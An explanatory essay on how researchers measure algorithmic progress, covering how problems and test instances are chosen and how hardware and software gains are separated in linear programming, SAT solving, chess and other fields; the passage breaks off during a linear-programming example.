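# Measuring algorithmic progress: choosing problems for their economic importance or for their available data

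## What algorithmic progress is and why the choice of problems matters

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure by which a computer solves a problem. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of better procedures, which let a computer reach the same result with less work. Along with faster hardware, it is a main reason computers have become more capable over time. Researchers can't measure it on every problem that computers solve, so they measure it on a few and generalise. Their conclusions therefore depend heavily on which problems they choose.

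### The production-planning example

In 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a body of senior scientists who advise the US President, wrote that in many areas gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". Sherry and Thompson (2021) took that claim as their starting point in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, quoted the main evidence for it at length.

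The evidence was an example from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician at the Zuse Institute in Berlin. One production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, which was roughly 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and multiplied it by a factor of about 43,000 for better algorithms. The model was a linear program, which finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when the cost and all the limits on the plan are weighted sums of the quantities to choose.

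The 82-year figure looks like an extrapolation. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes what appears to be the same test. Robert Bixby founded CPLEX and Gurobi, two commercial programs that solve such models. Grötschel drew on his material, and *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)* (Borndörfer and Grötschel, 2012) credits him with much of its information and some of its slides. The model in Bixby's test had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve it on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. That run began in November 2002. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, which is 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by Grötschel's hardware factor of 1,000 gives about 82 years. So the software factor seems to come from a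 real run, with the hardware factor added afterwards as a round number.

Bixby identifies the algorithm as George Dantzig's primal simplex method, which dates from 1947. Much of the 43,500-fold improvement therefore seems to have come from better implementations of an old method, so "algorithms" in the council's claim has to include better programming as well as new ideas.

Sherry and Thompson don't dispute the arithmetic, but they object that linear solvers are "just a single example", with no guarantee that algorithms for other problems improved in the same way. They went on to collect 113 families of algorithms from textbooks. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) had already said more bluntly that whoever picked the production-planning model very likely wanted an example with a large speedup. The council said it turned to numerical work because gains elsewhere were hard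 to quantify. It thought that algorithms for speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics had also improved remarkably, but that those gains were as much in the quality of the answers as in the running time.

### Problems, instances and rates

An algorithmic problem is a task stated in general form, such as sorting a list or linear programming, that different algorithms can solve. An instance is one concrete case of the problem. The diet problem, an early instance of linear programming, is to find the cheapest combination of foods that meets a person's daily nutritional needs. Borndörfer and Grötschel recount that the US Army's version had 77 variables and 9 constraints, and that solving it in 1947 took 120 person-days on hand-operated desk calculators. The production-planning model is also an instance of linear programming, with about 20,000 times as many variables.

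Algorithmic progress, in the strict sense, is the reduction over time in the computation needed to get the same result on the same hardware. A speedup is the old amount of computation divided by the new amount, so a speedup of 2 means the new algorithm needs half the computation.

Studies cover different spans of years, so to compare them we convert each speedup into an annual rate, the constant yearly factor that would compound to the same total. For a speedup S over t years, the rate is S^(1/t). A 16-fold speedup in four years is a factor of 2 a year, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Speedups multiply from year to year, so dividing 16 by 4 gives the wrong answer. Grötschel's 43,000-fold speedup from algorithms over fifteen years is a factor of about 2.0 a year, and his 1,000-fold speedup from processors is about 1.6 a year.

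Some authors prefer to give a doubling time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some quantities must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years. That is a factor of about 1.9 a year.

Comparing the computation needed for "the same result" requires choosing which result to use. To measure progress between 2020 and 2024, one could ask how much less computation the 2024 algorithms need to match the results of 2020, or how much more the 2020 algorithms would need to match the results of 2024. Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the two answers may differ and that people often conflate them. A linear program has an exact optimum that old and new solvers must both reach, so the choice there is which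 instances to use: those the old solvers could manage, or those people want to solve now.

### Separating software from hardware

Programs run faster today than in 1988 partly because hardware has improved. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the best mixed-integer solvers have become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s through improvements in both algorithms and hardware. Calculating the rate of algorithmic progress from this total requires separating the two contributions.

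The usual way to separate software gains from hardware gains is to run old and new programs on the same machine, as in Bixby's test. Any remaining difference must come from the software. The method requires old programs that still run, and commercial solvers suit it unusually well. Hernandez and Brown call progress in linear programming easy to track because CPLEX and Gurobi came out in distinct releases, which researchers can compare on fixed hardware.

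In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 with the best from 2020. To measure the hardware gain separately, they ran the same old program on 33 linear programs, first on an 870 MHz Pentium III and then on a modern processor. The modern processor was 21 times faster on average, but the speedup ranged from 16 to nearly 47 times across instances, so even the hardware factor depends on which problems are tested. A second test, on network-flow problems, gave a speedup of about 20, though the new processor ran half as fast when its other cores were busy. They estimated that hardware made solvers about 20 times faster, while better algorithms made them about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs.

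One can also reverse the experiment and run new software on an old machine. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did both in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020). They studied Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. They compared modern solvers on twenty-year-old hardware with twenty-year-old solvers on modern hardware. The two combinations solved similar numbers of instances, and the researchers concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

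The experimenters in both studies acknowledge that neither version of the experiment cleanly separates algorithmic gains from hardware gains. Koch and colleagues found that twenty years is about the limit for getting old solvers to run at all. A program from 2001 cannot make full use of a modern processor's instructions, cores and memory, and a program written for those features will not start on the old machine. A comparison on new hardware therefore counts some of the hardware's contribution as algorithmic progress. A comparison on old hardware understates algorithmic progress, because the new programs lose advantages that their designers counted on.

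### What a measured average describes

Even if the split were perfect, the researcher would have one annual rate for each problem in the study. The average of those rates describes the problems in the sample. Whether it also describes algorithms in general depends on how the researcher chose the problems, however careful the timing.

The sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws the problems to measure, such as a textbook's table of contents or a competition's archive. Selection bias is the error that arises when a problem's chance of entering the sample is related to how fast its algorithms improved.

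A hypothetical example shows how large such an error can be. Suppose that algorithms for two out of ten problems become twice as fast every year, while those for the other eight don't improve. The average yearly speedup factor is 2^(2/10), or about 1.15, using the geometric mean because speedups multiply. If records exist only for the two problems with improving algorithms, the study reports a factor of 2. If records had survived at random, an estimate from two problems would still be noisy, but it would not be biased towards fast progress.

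Linear and mixed-integer programming do seem to lean that way. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field in which more algorithmic progress had been measured over the same period. Grace remarks that mixed-integer programming came to notice after the fact, because of its performance gains. The rate of progress also depends on the years measured. The speed of solving Grötschel's example doubled every year up to 2003, whereas the ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues found for linear programs over the following two decades is only about 12% a year. The figures are compatible, because the first comes from a single very large model and the second is an average over many. Even Bixby, no sceptic about solvers, wrote in 2015 that linear programming algorithms had made little progress since 2004.

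Grace argues that unrepresentative samples are harmless for many purposes, because an optimistic sample gives a better picture of the high end of progress, as long as readers treat it that way. This seems right for a forecaster who wants an upper range. The argument helps PCAST less, because "in many areas" is a claim about breadth, which one fast problem cannot support.

People who measure algorithmic progress have had four main grounds for choosing a problem:

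- Records exist, because somebody kept the old programs or published results year after year.
- Money depends on the problem, in the sense that a large share of computing time, or of spending on it, goes to solving it.
- Experts call the problem basic, for instance by giving it a place in the standard textbooks.
- The problem resembles AI, so that progress on it might carry over to AI systems.

A problem can meet more than one of these criteria. Grötschel considers linear programming, from a commercial point of view, the most important development in twentieth-century mathematics, and companies' willingness to pay for solvers also produced the dated releases that researchers now compare. But a problem can also use a great deal of computing time inside a company without leaving a public record of how its algorithms improved.

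### Why forecasters of AI ask

Katja Grace wrote her 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research group concerned with the effects of advanced AI. She expected that the smartest minds would one day be software, and that their intelligence could then rise as quickly as the underlying algorithms improved. To estimate that speed, she examined the history of existing algorithms in six domains. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, might also take between six months and five years.

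She did not treat this as a firm prediction. Past rates are weak evidence about progress after human-level AI, because software minds might be more productive researchers than people and their economic value would probably attract far more investment. She wanted to know how much improvement a given amount of work produces, which forecasters now call returns to research effort. But effort is harder to measure than results, and most of the data she could collect was about results.

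Researchers still cite the older measurements in work on AI. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues review the studies of linear programming, mixed-integer programming and SAT as background to their own estimate for language models. If a forecaster applied Grace's rule of thumb to these numbers, the forecast would depend on the choice of sample. Grötschel's production-planning model gives a doubling time of about one year, while the averages that Koch and colleagues report give about three and a half years for mixed-integer programs and about six for linear programs. All three figures come from the same narrow area of optimisation.

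## Problems chosen because records exist

Grace started from the available data when she chose the problems for her 2013 report. She called the report a collection of first glances and looked at areas "where improvement can be easily measured": SAT, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. When her institute announced the report online, a reader asked why these were natural domains to look at. Another commenter thought ease of getting data had largely decided the choice, "so as to start under the streetlight", a reference to an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

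### What leaves a usable record

To calculate a rate of progress, a researcher needs dated results on a fixed task, a score that is comparable across dates, and some knowledge of the hardware used for each result.

Such records come from only a few places. The organisers of repeated competitions, such as the one for SAT solvers, run all the entrants on the same machines and publish the times. Hobbyists keep rating lists of chess programs, and mathematicians keep tables of the largest numbers anyone has factored. Sometimes old software still runs and can be tested against new software. In the discussion of Grace's report, a commenter cited a test of the browser that became Firefox. Its first release, from 2002, ran a set of JavaScript programs 134 times slower than a 2012 version of Chrome on the same hardware, or a factor of about 1.6 a year. That rate rests on a single benchmark, because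 the others did not run on both browsers.

Keeping a score stable is hard. Chess programs, for example, have Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points, with a draw counting as half. A 50-point lead means a score of about 57%, and a 200-point lead about 76%. But *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) warns that an Elo rating is valid only within the pool of players that produced it, so every engine in its experiments played the same panel of opponents.

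The measured gap between two programs can depend heavily on the pool of opponents. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program that has been among the strongest for over a decade, test new versions against old ones. Their tests put version 13 at 631 points above version 3. A public list with many engines put the same gap at 379 points, as the LessWrong user hippke noted in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Ratings also shift when a list's maintainers change their methods. Grace found that the top programs on one list all lost around 200 points at the start of 2012, although the 2011 software was still available.

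Hardware is the detail people most often fail to record. Protein folding, the prediction of a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, has a regular competition with a clear score from 0 to 100. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, reviewed around 200 papers from seven rounds of the competition. They could extract the computing power used from only five of those papers, and for one of the five they had to estimate it.

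Some problems have even fewer usable records. Thompson and colleagues also wanted to study how computing helps oil companies find oil. Each of the four firms they looked at uses a supercomputer more powerful than the one that produces the US national weather forecast, but they could use data from only one firm, BP. ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's drilling success rate jumped between 0 and 100% from year to year, which the researchers did not believe. Oil exploration is clearly worth a lot of money, but it would be missing from most samples of problems chosen for their available data.

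Other records are incomplete. Grace collected results for 16 algorithms, published over nine years, on a public set of 48 employee-scheduling test cases, but most combinations of algorithm and test case had no result. Some of the algorithms' designers wanted a method that worked on a broad range of problems rather than one that got the best score. Developers in general also want their programs to be easy to use and maintain, but nobody records those qualities from year to year.

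### What Grace found in chess, Go, factoring and physics

Chess had the richest record. Grace combined three rating lists with older estimates and found that the best programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Most of that history mixes hardware gains with software gains, because later programs usually ran on faster machines. To separate them, she needed to know how many points a faster machine adds, and the evidence on that was poor.

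In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each extra move of lookahead added about 200 points up to a rating of 2,000, and less after that. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that looking one move further ahead takes a machine six times as fast. A rule of thumb on chess forums was that doubling the processor's speed added 60 points. Grace concluded only that these very noisy estimates were consistent with hardware having supplied about half of the progress.

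Gains from faster hardware and better software are easily confused. In 2008, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which keeps one of the rating lists, moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time that a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The top rating jumped. Grace compared this with two other lists whose keepers had not changed their hardware then, and found smaller jumps. The difference was roughly 120 points, which was also the average program's gain on the Swedish list. So both the faster computer and the new program seem to have contributed, and Grace could tell only because other people kept separate lists.

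Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap, an extra piece that the weaker player gets on the board at the start to make the game even. The early evidence comes from a competition that ran until 2000, in which the winning program played strong young teenagers for prizes. The handicap that a program needed in order to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not fall over another three years. Later ratings come from an online server where the programs' owners could use any hardware, and they tended to bring better machines to more important tournaments.

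Experiments with individual Go programs suggested that doubling the computation added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace judged from this that hardware could account for around half of the progress in Go as well. But the early Go records mostly cover playing strength. When Thompson and colleagues later studied Go, they found very little information about the computers that ran the early programs, even after writing to developers, so their analysis of computing power starts in 1990.

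Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a large number. The largest number anyone had factored grew from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or about 5.5 digits a year. The task and the score are clear, but teams seem to have had no particular time limit, and the computing time behind each record rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990, even after a rough adjustment for processor speed. A researcher could still isolate the algorithmic part of the progress by working out how much more computation each extra digit should require with a fixed algorithm. Grace could not find a reasonable figure for this, and she left open how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms.

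For physics she relied on *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report by David Keyes and colleagues. One of its graphs shows that software contributed about as much as hardware to improvements in magnetic fusion simulations. A more dramatic example in the report is the simulation of spin systems, which are simple models of magnetism. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers improved these simulations by three orders of magnitude, and better theory and algorithms added another seven. That is a factor of about 1.3 a year from hardware and 1.9 a year from theory and algorithms.

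This appears to be the clearest separation of the four, but the fusion graph came with little explanation of how it was made. Keyes and colleagues were also making a case for supporting large simulations, and Grace thought they had probably chosen examples that showed progress.

Overall, she estimated that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, repeated the figure "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) and added that nobody had updated the underlying data points since 2013. The data are best read as a history of a few fields up to that year.

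### Chess measurements since 2013

Researchers have done more to improve on the old record in chess than in any other domain. The yearly trend held up well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* extends the Swedish list to 2018 and treats progress as a straight line whose only notable break is a jump in 2008, equal to about four years of normal gains.

Researchers continued to disagree about how much hardware and software each contributed. Thompson and colleagues assembled a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, in which ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and the computing power used grew by 38% a year. They found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength, which seems to leave much less for algorithms than the half Grace attributed to them.

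The 88% describes how closely strength followed computing power across 31 programs. Both rose for six decades, so the fit would also be close if algorithms had improved steadily over that period. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers know from direct experiments that more computing improves results. That is surely right, but it doesn't show how much of the historical gain came from more computing.

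A better test is to move programs between machines, as Fichte and colleagues did with SAT solvers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed such a test for chess engines in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version. He wanted to know how little computing a new engine needs to beat an old one on the old one's hardware, and how much computing an old engine needs to beat a new one on modern hardware. The second comparison would also include the effect of adapting to bigger computers.

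By then hippke had already estimated how well new chess engines would play on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he estimated that a modern Stockfish running on a 1994 desktop processor would play at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he estimated Stockfish 8's rating at around 3,000 points with the computing power of a 1997 PC, compared with 3,400 under tournament conditions.

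Running an old engine on a new machine was harder. The obvious candidate, the 1997 version of Fritz, used a private interface that doesn't work with modern testing tools. So hippke tried Rebel 6.0, whose author had adapted it to the modern standard. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. The Elo formula gives an infinite gap for a score of 100%, so the match showed only that Rebel was much worse.

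He settled for comparing Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, released about eight years apart. A good desktop processor became about 8 times faster over that period, while the old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one, which is a software speedup of about 1.5 times a year. Running Stockfish 3 on the faster hardware raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the gap between the versions on the public rating list and 30% of the gap in the developers' own tests, so algorithms account for between 50 and 70% of the improvement, depending on which gap one uses. The games were very short, at 30 seconds or less.

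This result probably overstates progress at the frontier. Houdini was the top-rated program when Grace wrote in 2013, so Stockfish 3 was behind the leader, and some of its later gain was catching up. The same problem affects any measure that compares today's top-rated program with its own earlier versions.

In 2020 Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the first release with the network roughly 130 points above the previous one. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, converts Stockfish's ratings into software efficiency and also shows a clear jump at that date.

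The Computer Chess Index (2026) gives three more recent ratings for each version of Stockfish and lists one processor for the tests. Between version 8 in November 2016 and version 18 in January 2026, the ratings rose by 521, 348 and 356 points, or about 38 to 56 points a year. If the hardware was the same throughout, the whole gain came from software. If half of Grace's 50 points a year came from software, that would be only 25. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different rating pools and the new ones follow a single program, but they show no sign that software progress in chess has stopped.

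Some of the new gain comes from training computation, which a match between two programs doesn't measure. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. Its team trained the network, which users download for free, on hundreds of billions of positions scored by another engine's network. Christiano had asked experimenters to exclude, where possible, any knowledge that took more computing to produce than the old engine's developers could have afforded, because including it would make the test exaggerate what human research achieved.

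The developers also sometimes describe progress as speed at equal quality, which is closer to a speedup than an Elo rating is. They say Stockfish 17 analyses games at least 6 times faster than Stockfish 14 at roughly the same quality. The releases were a little over three years apart, so speed increased by an average factor of at least 1.7 a year.

### How available records push the rate up

In her section "On Selection", Grace gives several reasons why her sources could mislead. One is that people tend to talk about algorithms that have improved unusually fast. For example, a commenter on her report mentioned a talk on verifiable computation, which lets one computer check that another has done a calculation correctly. According to the talk, the methods had improved by 20 orders of magnitude in three years. A method that had become 5% faster would probably not have been mentioned. Grace acknowledged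 that unusually slow progress can be noticeable too, but she thought readers should in many cases treat the estimates as optimistic.

Another reason is that authors choose examples to make a case. The physics report is her main example. Authors can pick the problem, the starting year and the old method to compare against, and each choice can raise the measured rate of progress. Readers usually can't find out which examples an author left out, so they can't tell how large the effect is.

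Grace called the selection effect of benchmarks "more ambiguous", though she thought it could be significant. Competitions presumably direct developers' efforts towards whatever the organisers score, and developers can tune their programs to public test cases. Grace looked for tuning in the SAT competition and found little sign of it, since solvers improved more on random instances, which the organisers replace each year, than on reused ones.

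Some qualities are hard to measure at all. Researchers can easily count the errors that voice-recognition software makes in a quiet room with a known list of sentences, but it is much harder to measure the range of real situations where the software works well, weighted by how often people want to use it in them. Grace expected the easily measured quality to improve faster, especially when developers use the measure to guide their work, so she thought most of her own figures would overestimate the progress people care about.

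A better choice of problems would address only some of these effects. Attention and motive affect which problems get into the sample. Benchmarks and vague qualities would remain an issue even in a random sample, because the score for each problem could still improve more than its usefulness. Grace did not quantify any of these effects.

### How they can also push it down

The opposite bias is also plausible. A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that chess has a long, smooth record because progress came slowly and steadily from many small tricks. If one paper cuts the computation for a problem by 20 orders of magnitude, the problem goes from impossible to easy, leaving no long curve to study. A researcher who wants decades of consistent data would tend to miss such a problem.

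This seems right in general but somewhat overstated for chess, where neural networks were more than a small trick. Still, the 130-point gain in 2020 equals less than three years of progress at the old rate.

Calculating a speedup also requires a finite number for both the old algorithm and the new one. If the old algorithm could not finish the task, or lost every game as Rebel did, there is no ratio to report. Researchers then tend to drop the case or switch to a less demanding comparison, and the largest improvements are the most likely to go unmeasured.

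Old benchmarks also become less sensitive to progress. Top chess engines now draw so often that Stefan Pohl, who keeps a rating list, starts games from unbalanced openings. Even so, 49.5% of the 120,000 games on his list were draws, and Black won only 0.8%. An engine can therefore improve without its results changing much. Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, whereas the three ratings in the Computer Chess Index rose by 31, 10 and 27.

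Data compression has a firmer limit, because information theory sets a minimum average size for compressed data. Commenters on Grace's report pointed out that fast methods already come close to that minimum. A long record of compression programs would therefore show little progress, no matter how much talent went into them.

Developers may also lose interest in an old level of play, since tournaments today don't reward writing the best possible engine for a 1995 PC. Christiano noted that testing a new engine at an old level understates progress if people have stopped working on that level.

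### Does an optimistic sample still help?

Grace argues that an optimistic sample still shows the high end of progress. This holds if the high end means rates that have actually occurred, since one well-measured case of software doubling in speed every year is enough to show that such a rate is possible. But the sample does not set an upper limit. Slow and steady problems can also be more likely to have records, so the fastest progress outside the sample may be well above the fastest in it. The talk on verifiable computation suggests this, if it is accurate.

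Rates at the slow end of Grace's sample also changed. In 2013 she reported that many areas of machine learning were making "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. Four years later AI Impacts warned readers that machine learning in particular had seen more progress very recently. A forecaster who had taken the 2013 figures as the range of likely rates would have put machine learning near the bottom of that range.

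Grace also argued that a trend which holds robustly over a range probably continues outside it. The obvious candidate for such a trend is her finding that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. It appears in several of her domains, but the evidence is weak in at least three of them. In chess and Go the figure depends on rough guesses about how much faster hardware improves play, and in physics it comes from authors who were asking for support. The chess trend of about 50 points a year is much better supported and has roughly continued, but it covers only one game.

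### Assessments planned in advance

Grace's rule was to rely more on assessments planned before anyone knew how the algorithms would perform. She therefore trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems singled out early more than ones picked after some progress. An organiser who doesn't yet know the results can't use them to choose the test cases. Her SAT data fit the rule, since surveys of instances chosen after the fact showed significantly faster progress than the competitions did.

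Chess tests are now often chosen before anyone knows the results. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20230325-0820* (2023) is part of a series that plays every development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against the same older release. Disappointing versions are included, so the series has no gaps where progress stalled. During the discussion of Christiano's prize, hippke likewise suggested that the community agree on a set of experiments, including how much memory to allow, before anyone ran them.

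For problems where nobody planned ahead, Grace suggested running historical algorithms on modern hardware. This would clearly improve on old tables of results, but as hippke found with Fritz, not every old program works with modern testing tools.

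## How the choice of test instances changes the measured rate

A researcher who decides to measure progress on SAT still has to choose which formulas to test, and solvers have improved a great deal on some and hardly at all on others. In the first of two samples of SAT instances in Grace's report, solvers got about 1.2 times faster a year. On one instance in the second sample, they got 5.6 times faster a year.

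### What a SAT solver does

Suppose that A, B and C might come to a party, under three conditions. At least one of A and B must come. If A comes, C must come too. B and C can't both come. As a logical formula, this is

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Each of the three variables is true if that person comes, so there are eight possible guest lists. Two of them work, so the formula is satisfiable: A and C without B, or B alone. You can check eight lists by hand, but each extra variable doubles the number, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments. Solvers have to find one that satisfies the formula, or prove that none does, without trying them all.

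Companies that design chips and software pay for satisfiability solving because it finds bugs. An engineer can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes a new circuit behave differently from its specification. A satisfying assignment describes an input that triggers the fault, and a proof that none exists shows that the circuit matches the specification.

### Competition instances and hand-picked instances

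Grace's first sample comes from the SAT competition, which has run every year or two since 2002. She used the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which tested solvers on 3,015 instances. Some came from industry, some were handcrafted, and the rest were random. To compare one contest with the next, she found 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive contests and that at least one program solved.

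On those 189 instances, the best solving time fell by an average of 35% over two years, or 19% a year, which is a speedup of about 1.24 times a year. Grace gives a lower range of 5 to 15% a year in her summary, depending on the type of instance, and about 10% in her conclusion. She doesn't explain the difference. The change also varied widely between instances. Most took between almost none and almost all of the old time, and a few took two to ten times as long as before.

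João Marques-Silva, who co-developed an influential solver called Grasp, compiled the second sample to illustrate how fast SAT solvers had improved. One instance, bf1355-638, took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. That is a speedup by a factor of about 180,000, or 5.6 per year.

Other rows of the same table give very different rates. The time to solve a second instance fell from 41 seconds to 0.02 seconds over the same seven years, a speedup of about threefold per year. A third instance, c6288, was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year listed, so a measurement based on it alone would show no progress.

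The starting year matters almost as much as the instance. Nearly all of the gain on bf1355-638 came between 1994 and 1996, when its solving time dropped from 1,805 seconds to 0.11. Over the next five years, solving it became only 11 times faster, or about 1.6 times a year. In a later comparison by Marques-Silva, the same instance took 311 seconds with a 1994 solver and 0.03 seconds with one from 2008, a gain of about 1.9 times a year.

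The two samples also cover different periods, so the difference between 1.24 and 5.6 doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Progress was probably faster in the late 1990s, when a method called clause learning took over. Older solvers guessed a value for one variable, followed the consequences, and backed up when they reached a contradiction. With clause learning, the solver adds a new condition to the formula after each contradiction so that it never repeats the same mistake.

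Grace also couldn't tell which machines Marques-Silva's times came from. If the 2001 times came from 2001 computers, and computers became 1.6 times faster each year, as Grötschel assumed, software would account for a speedup of about 3.5 times a year on bf1355-638, still far above the competition's rate.

### Averaging easy and hard instances

Grace combined the 189 instances into one rate by dividing each instance's later solving time by its earlier one and averaging the ratios, which gave every instance the same weight. The solving times covered about six orders of magnitude, so if she had instead added up the times for each contest, the slowest few instances would have determined the result.

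The way results are combined across test instances makes a large difference to the measured rate. Suppose the running time on one instance falls from 1 second to 0.5, and on another from 1,000 seconds to 900. The total time falls by about 10%, but the average of the two ratios, 0.5 and 0.9, is 0.7, a 30% reduction.

Grace points out that her method understates progress because solving times depend partly on luck, and an instance that happened to go quickly in the first contest gets too much weight. Suppose a solver doesn't change and takes either 1 or 4 seconds on each instance, at random. The four equally likely outcomes over two contests are 1 then 1, 1 then 4, 4 then 1, and 4 then 4. The ratios of the second time to the first are 1, 4, 0.25 and 1, which average 1.56, so the solver seems to have become 56% slower. A geometric mean would avoid the error, since the product of the four ratios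 is 1.

The competition stops a solver after a fixed time. Grace's average rates exclude instances that timed out in either contest, so that changes in which instances were solvable would not directly bias the result. But this also excludes every instance that went from unsolved to solved.

Harder instances improved faster. Grace sorted the 189 by their time in the earlier contest:

- The 20 that took under a second improved by 9% a year.
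- The 59 that took between 1 and 100 seconds improved by 14% a year.
- The 110 that took longer improved by 24% a year.

The overall figure of 19% therefore depends on the mix of instances. If the organisers had reused 110 easy instances and only 20 hard ones, with the same progress in each band, Grace's method would have given about 12%.

Some of this pattern may again be luck. An instance that took unusually long in the first contest is more likely to land in the hard band, and will then tend to look faster in the next one. The results for random instances strengthen this suspicion. The organisers generate new ones for each contest from the same distributions, and Grace compared the time at the 25th percentile of each distribution. Over two years, that time rose by 57% for distributions where it had started below one second, and fell to 12% of its earlier value for those where it had started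 above 100 seconds. It is unlikely that solvers became that much worse at easy formulas. The pattern disappears at the 75th percentile.

The choice of percentile also changes the overall rate for random instances, from 12% a year at the 25th to 29% at the 75th. Grace avoided the median because it jumps depending on whether it falls among the satisfiable or the unsatisfiable formulas. Roughly half the formulas in each distribution are satisfiable, and the two kinds take very different amounts of time to solve.

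Even within the period Grace studied, solving time fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% from 2009 to 2011. In 2011 the organisers switched to computers with a newer processor, a slightly lower clock speed and much more memory, but Grace thought this change was too small to explain the difference. The later comparison also had a larger share of hard instances, although progress was faster within each difficulty band as well.

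### Choosing instances for the time leap

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider faced a harder version of the same choice in their time-leap experiment, where they ran new solvers on a 1999 computer and old solvers on a 2019 computer. They needed instances that old solvers had some chance of finishing but that were still difficult for new solvers.

The researchers considered several collections of test instances. A set from 1992 was so easy that a modern solver finished almost every instance in less than a second. A library of more than 50,000 instances was also mostly easy and heavily skewed towards handcrafted and random formulas. Recent competitions had interesting instances, but some were too large to run on the old machine. The researchers chose 200 instances that others had sampled by difficulty from competitions in 2009 and 2012. They gave each solver 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory.

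*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* counts an instance as solved by a group of three solvers if any of them solved it. By that measure, the old solvers solved 87 instances on the old computer and 124 on the new one. The new solvers solved 124 on the old computer and 198 on the new one.

The exact tie depends on how one groups the solvers. New solvers on the old computer solved 94 instances on average, while old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Individual pairs can reverse this order. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved only 77 instances on the old computer, while siege, a solver from 2003, solved 93 on the new one. The researchers suspect that MapleSat19's designers tuned it for modern hardware. Grasp solved 73 instances on the old computer and 76 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress barely helped it.

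These are counts of solved instances, so they are hard to convert into an annual rate. With 198 out of 200 already solved, the set can also show almost no further progress. Because the researchers excluded instances too large for the old machine, the set probably leaves out some of the formulas on which modern solvers have gained most. The researchers warn that their conclusions might not hold for other sets of instances.

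They also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote several generations of them in a uniform style. This helps separate the effect of new ideas from that of better programming. On the new computer, Knuth's older method solved 4 of the 200 instances and his clause-learning solver solved 98. After he added a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula first, they solved 45 and 104. The apparent value of clause learning therefore depends heavily on whether the older method is also used with a preprocessor.

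Later work has made such comparisons easier to repeat. Fichte and colleagues describe an archive by Gilles Audemard and others that can compile and run almost every SAT solver ever released. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, introduced a way to measure progress in SAT on a benchmark that changes over time and divide the credit for it among several solvers. A changing benchmark is less likely to run out of difficult instances, but its rates for different years are measured on different instances.

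### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Suppose a workshop makes desks and bookcases. A desk takes 6 hours and 1 sheet of wood and earns $500. A bookcase takes 4 hours and 2 sheets and earns $400. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. Finding the most profitable plan means solving a linear program, and the solution is 3 desks and 1.5 bookcases, for $2,100.

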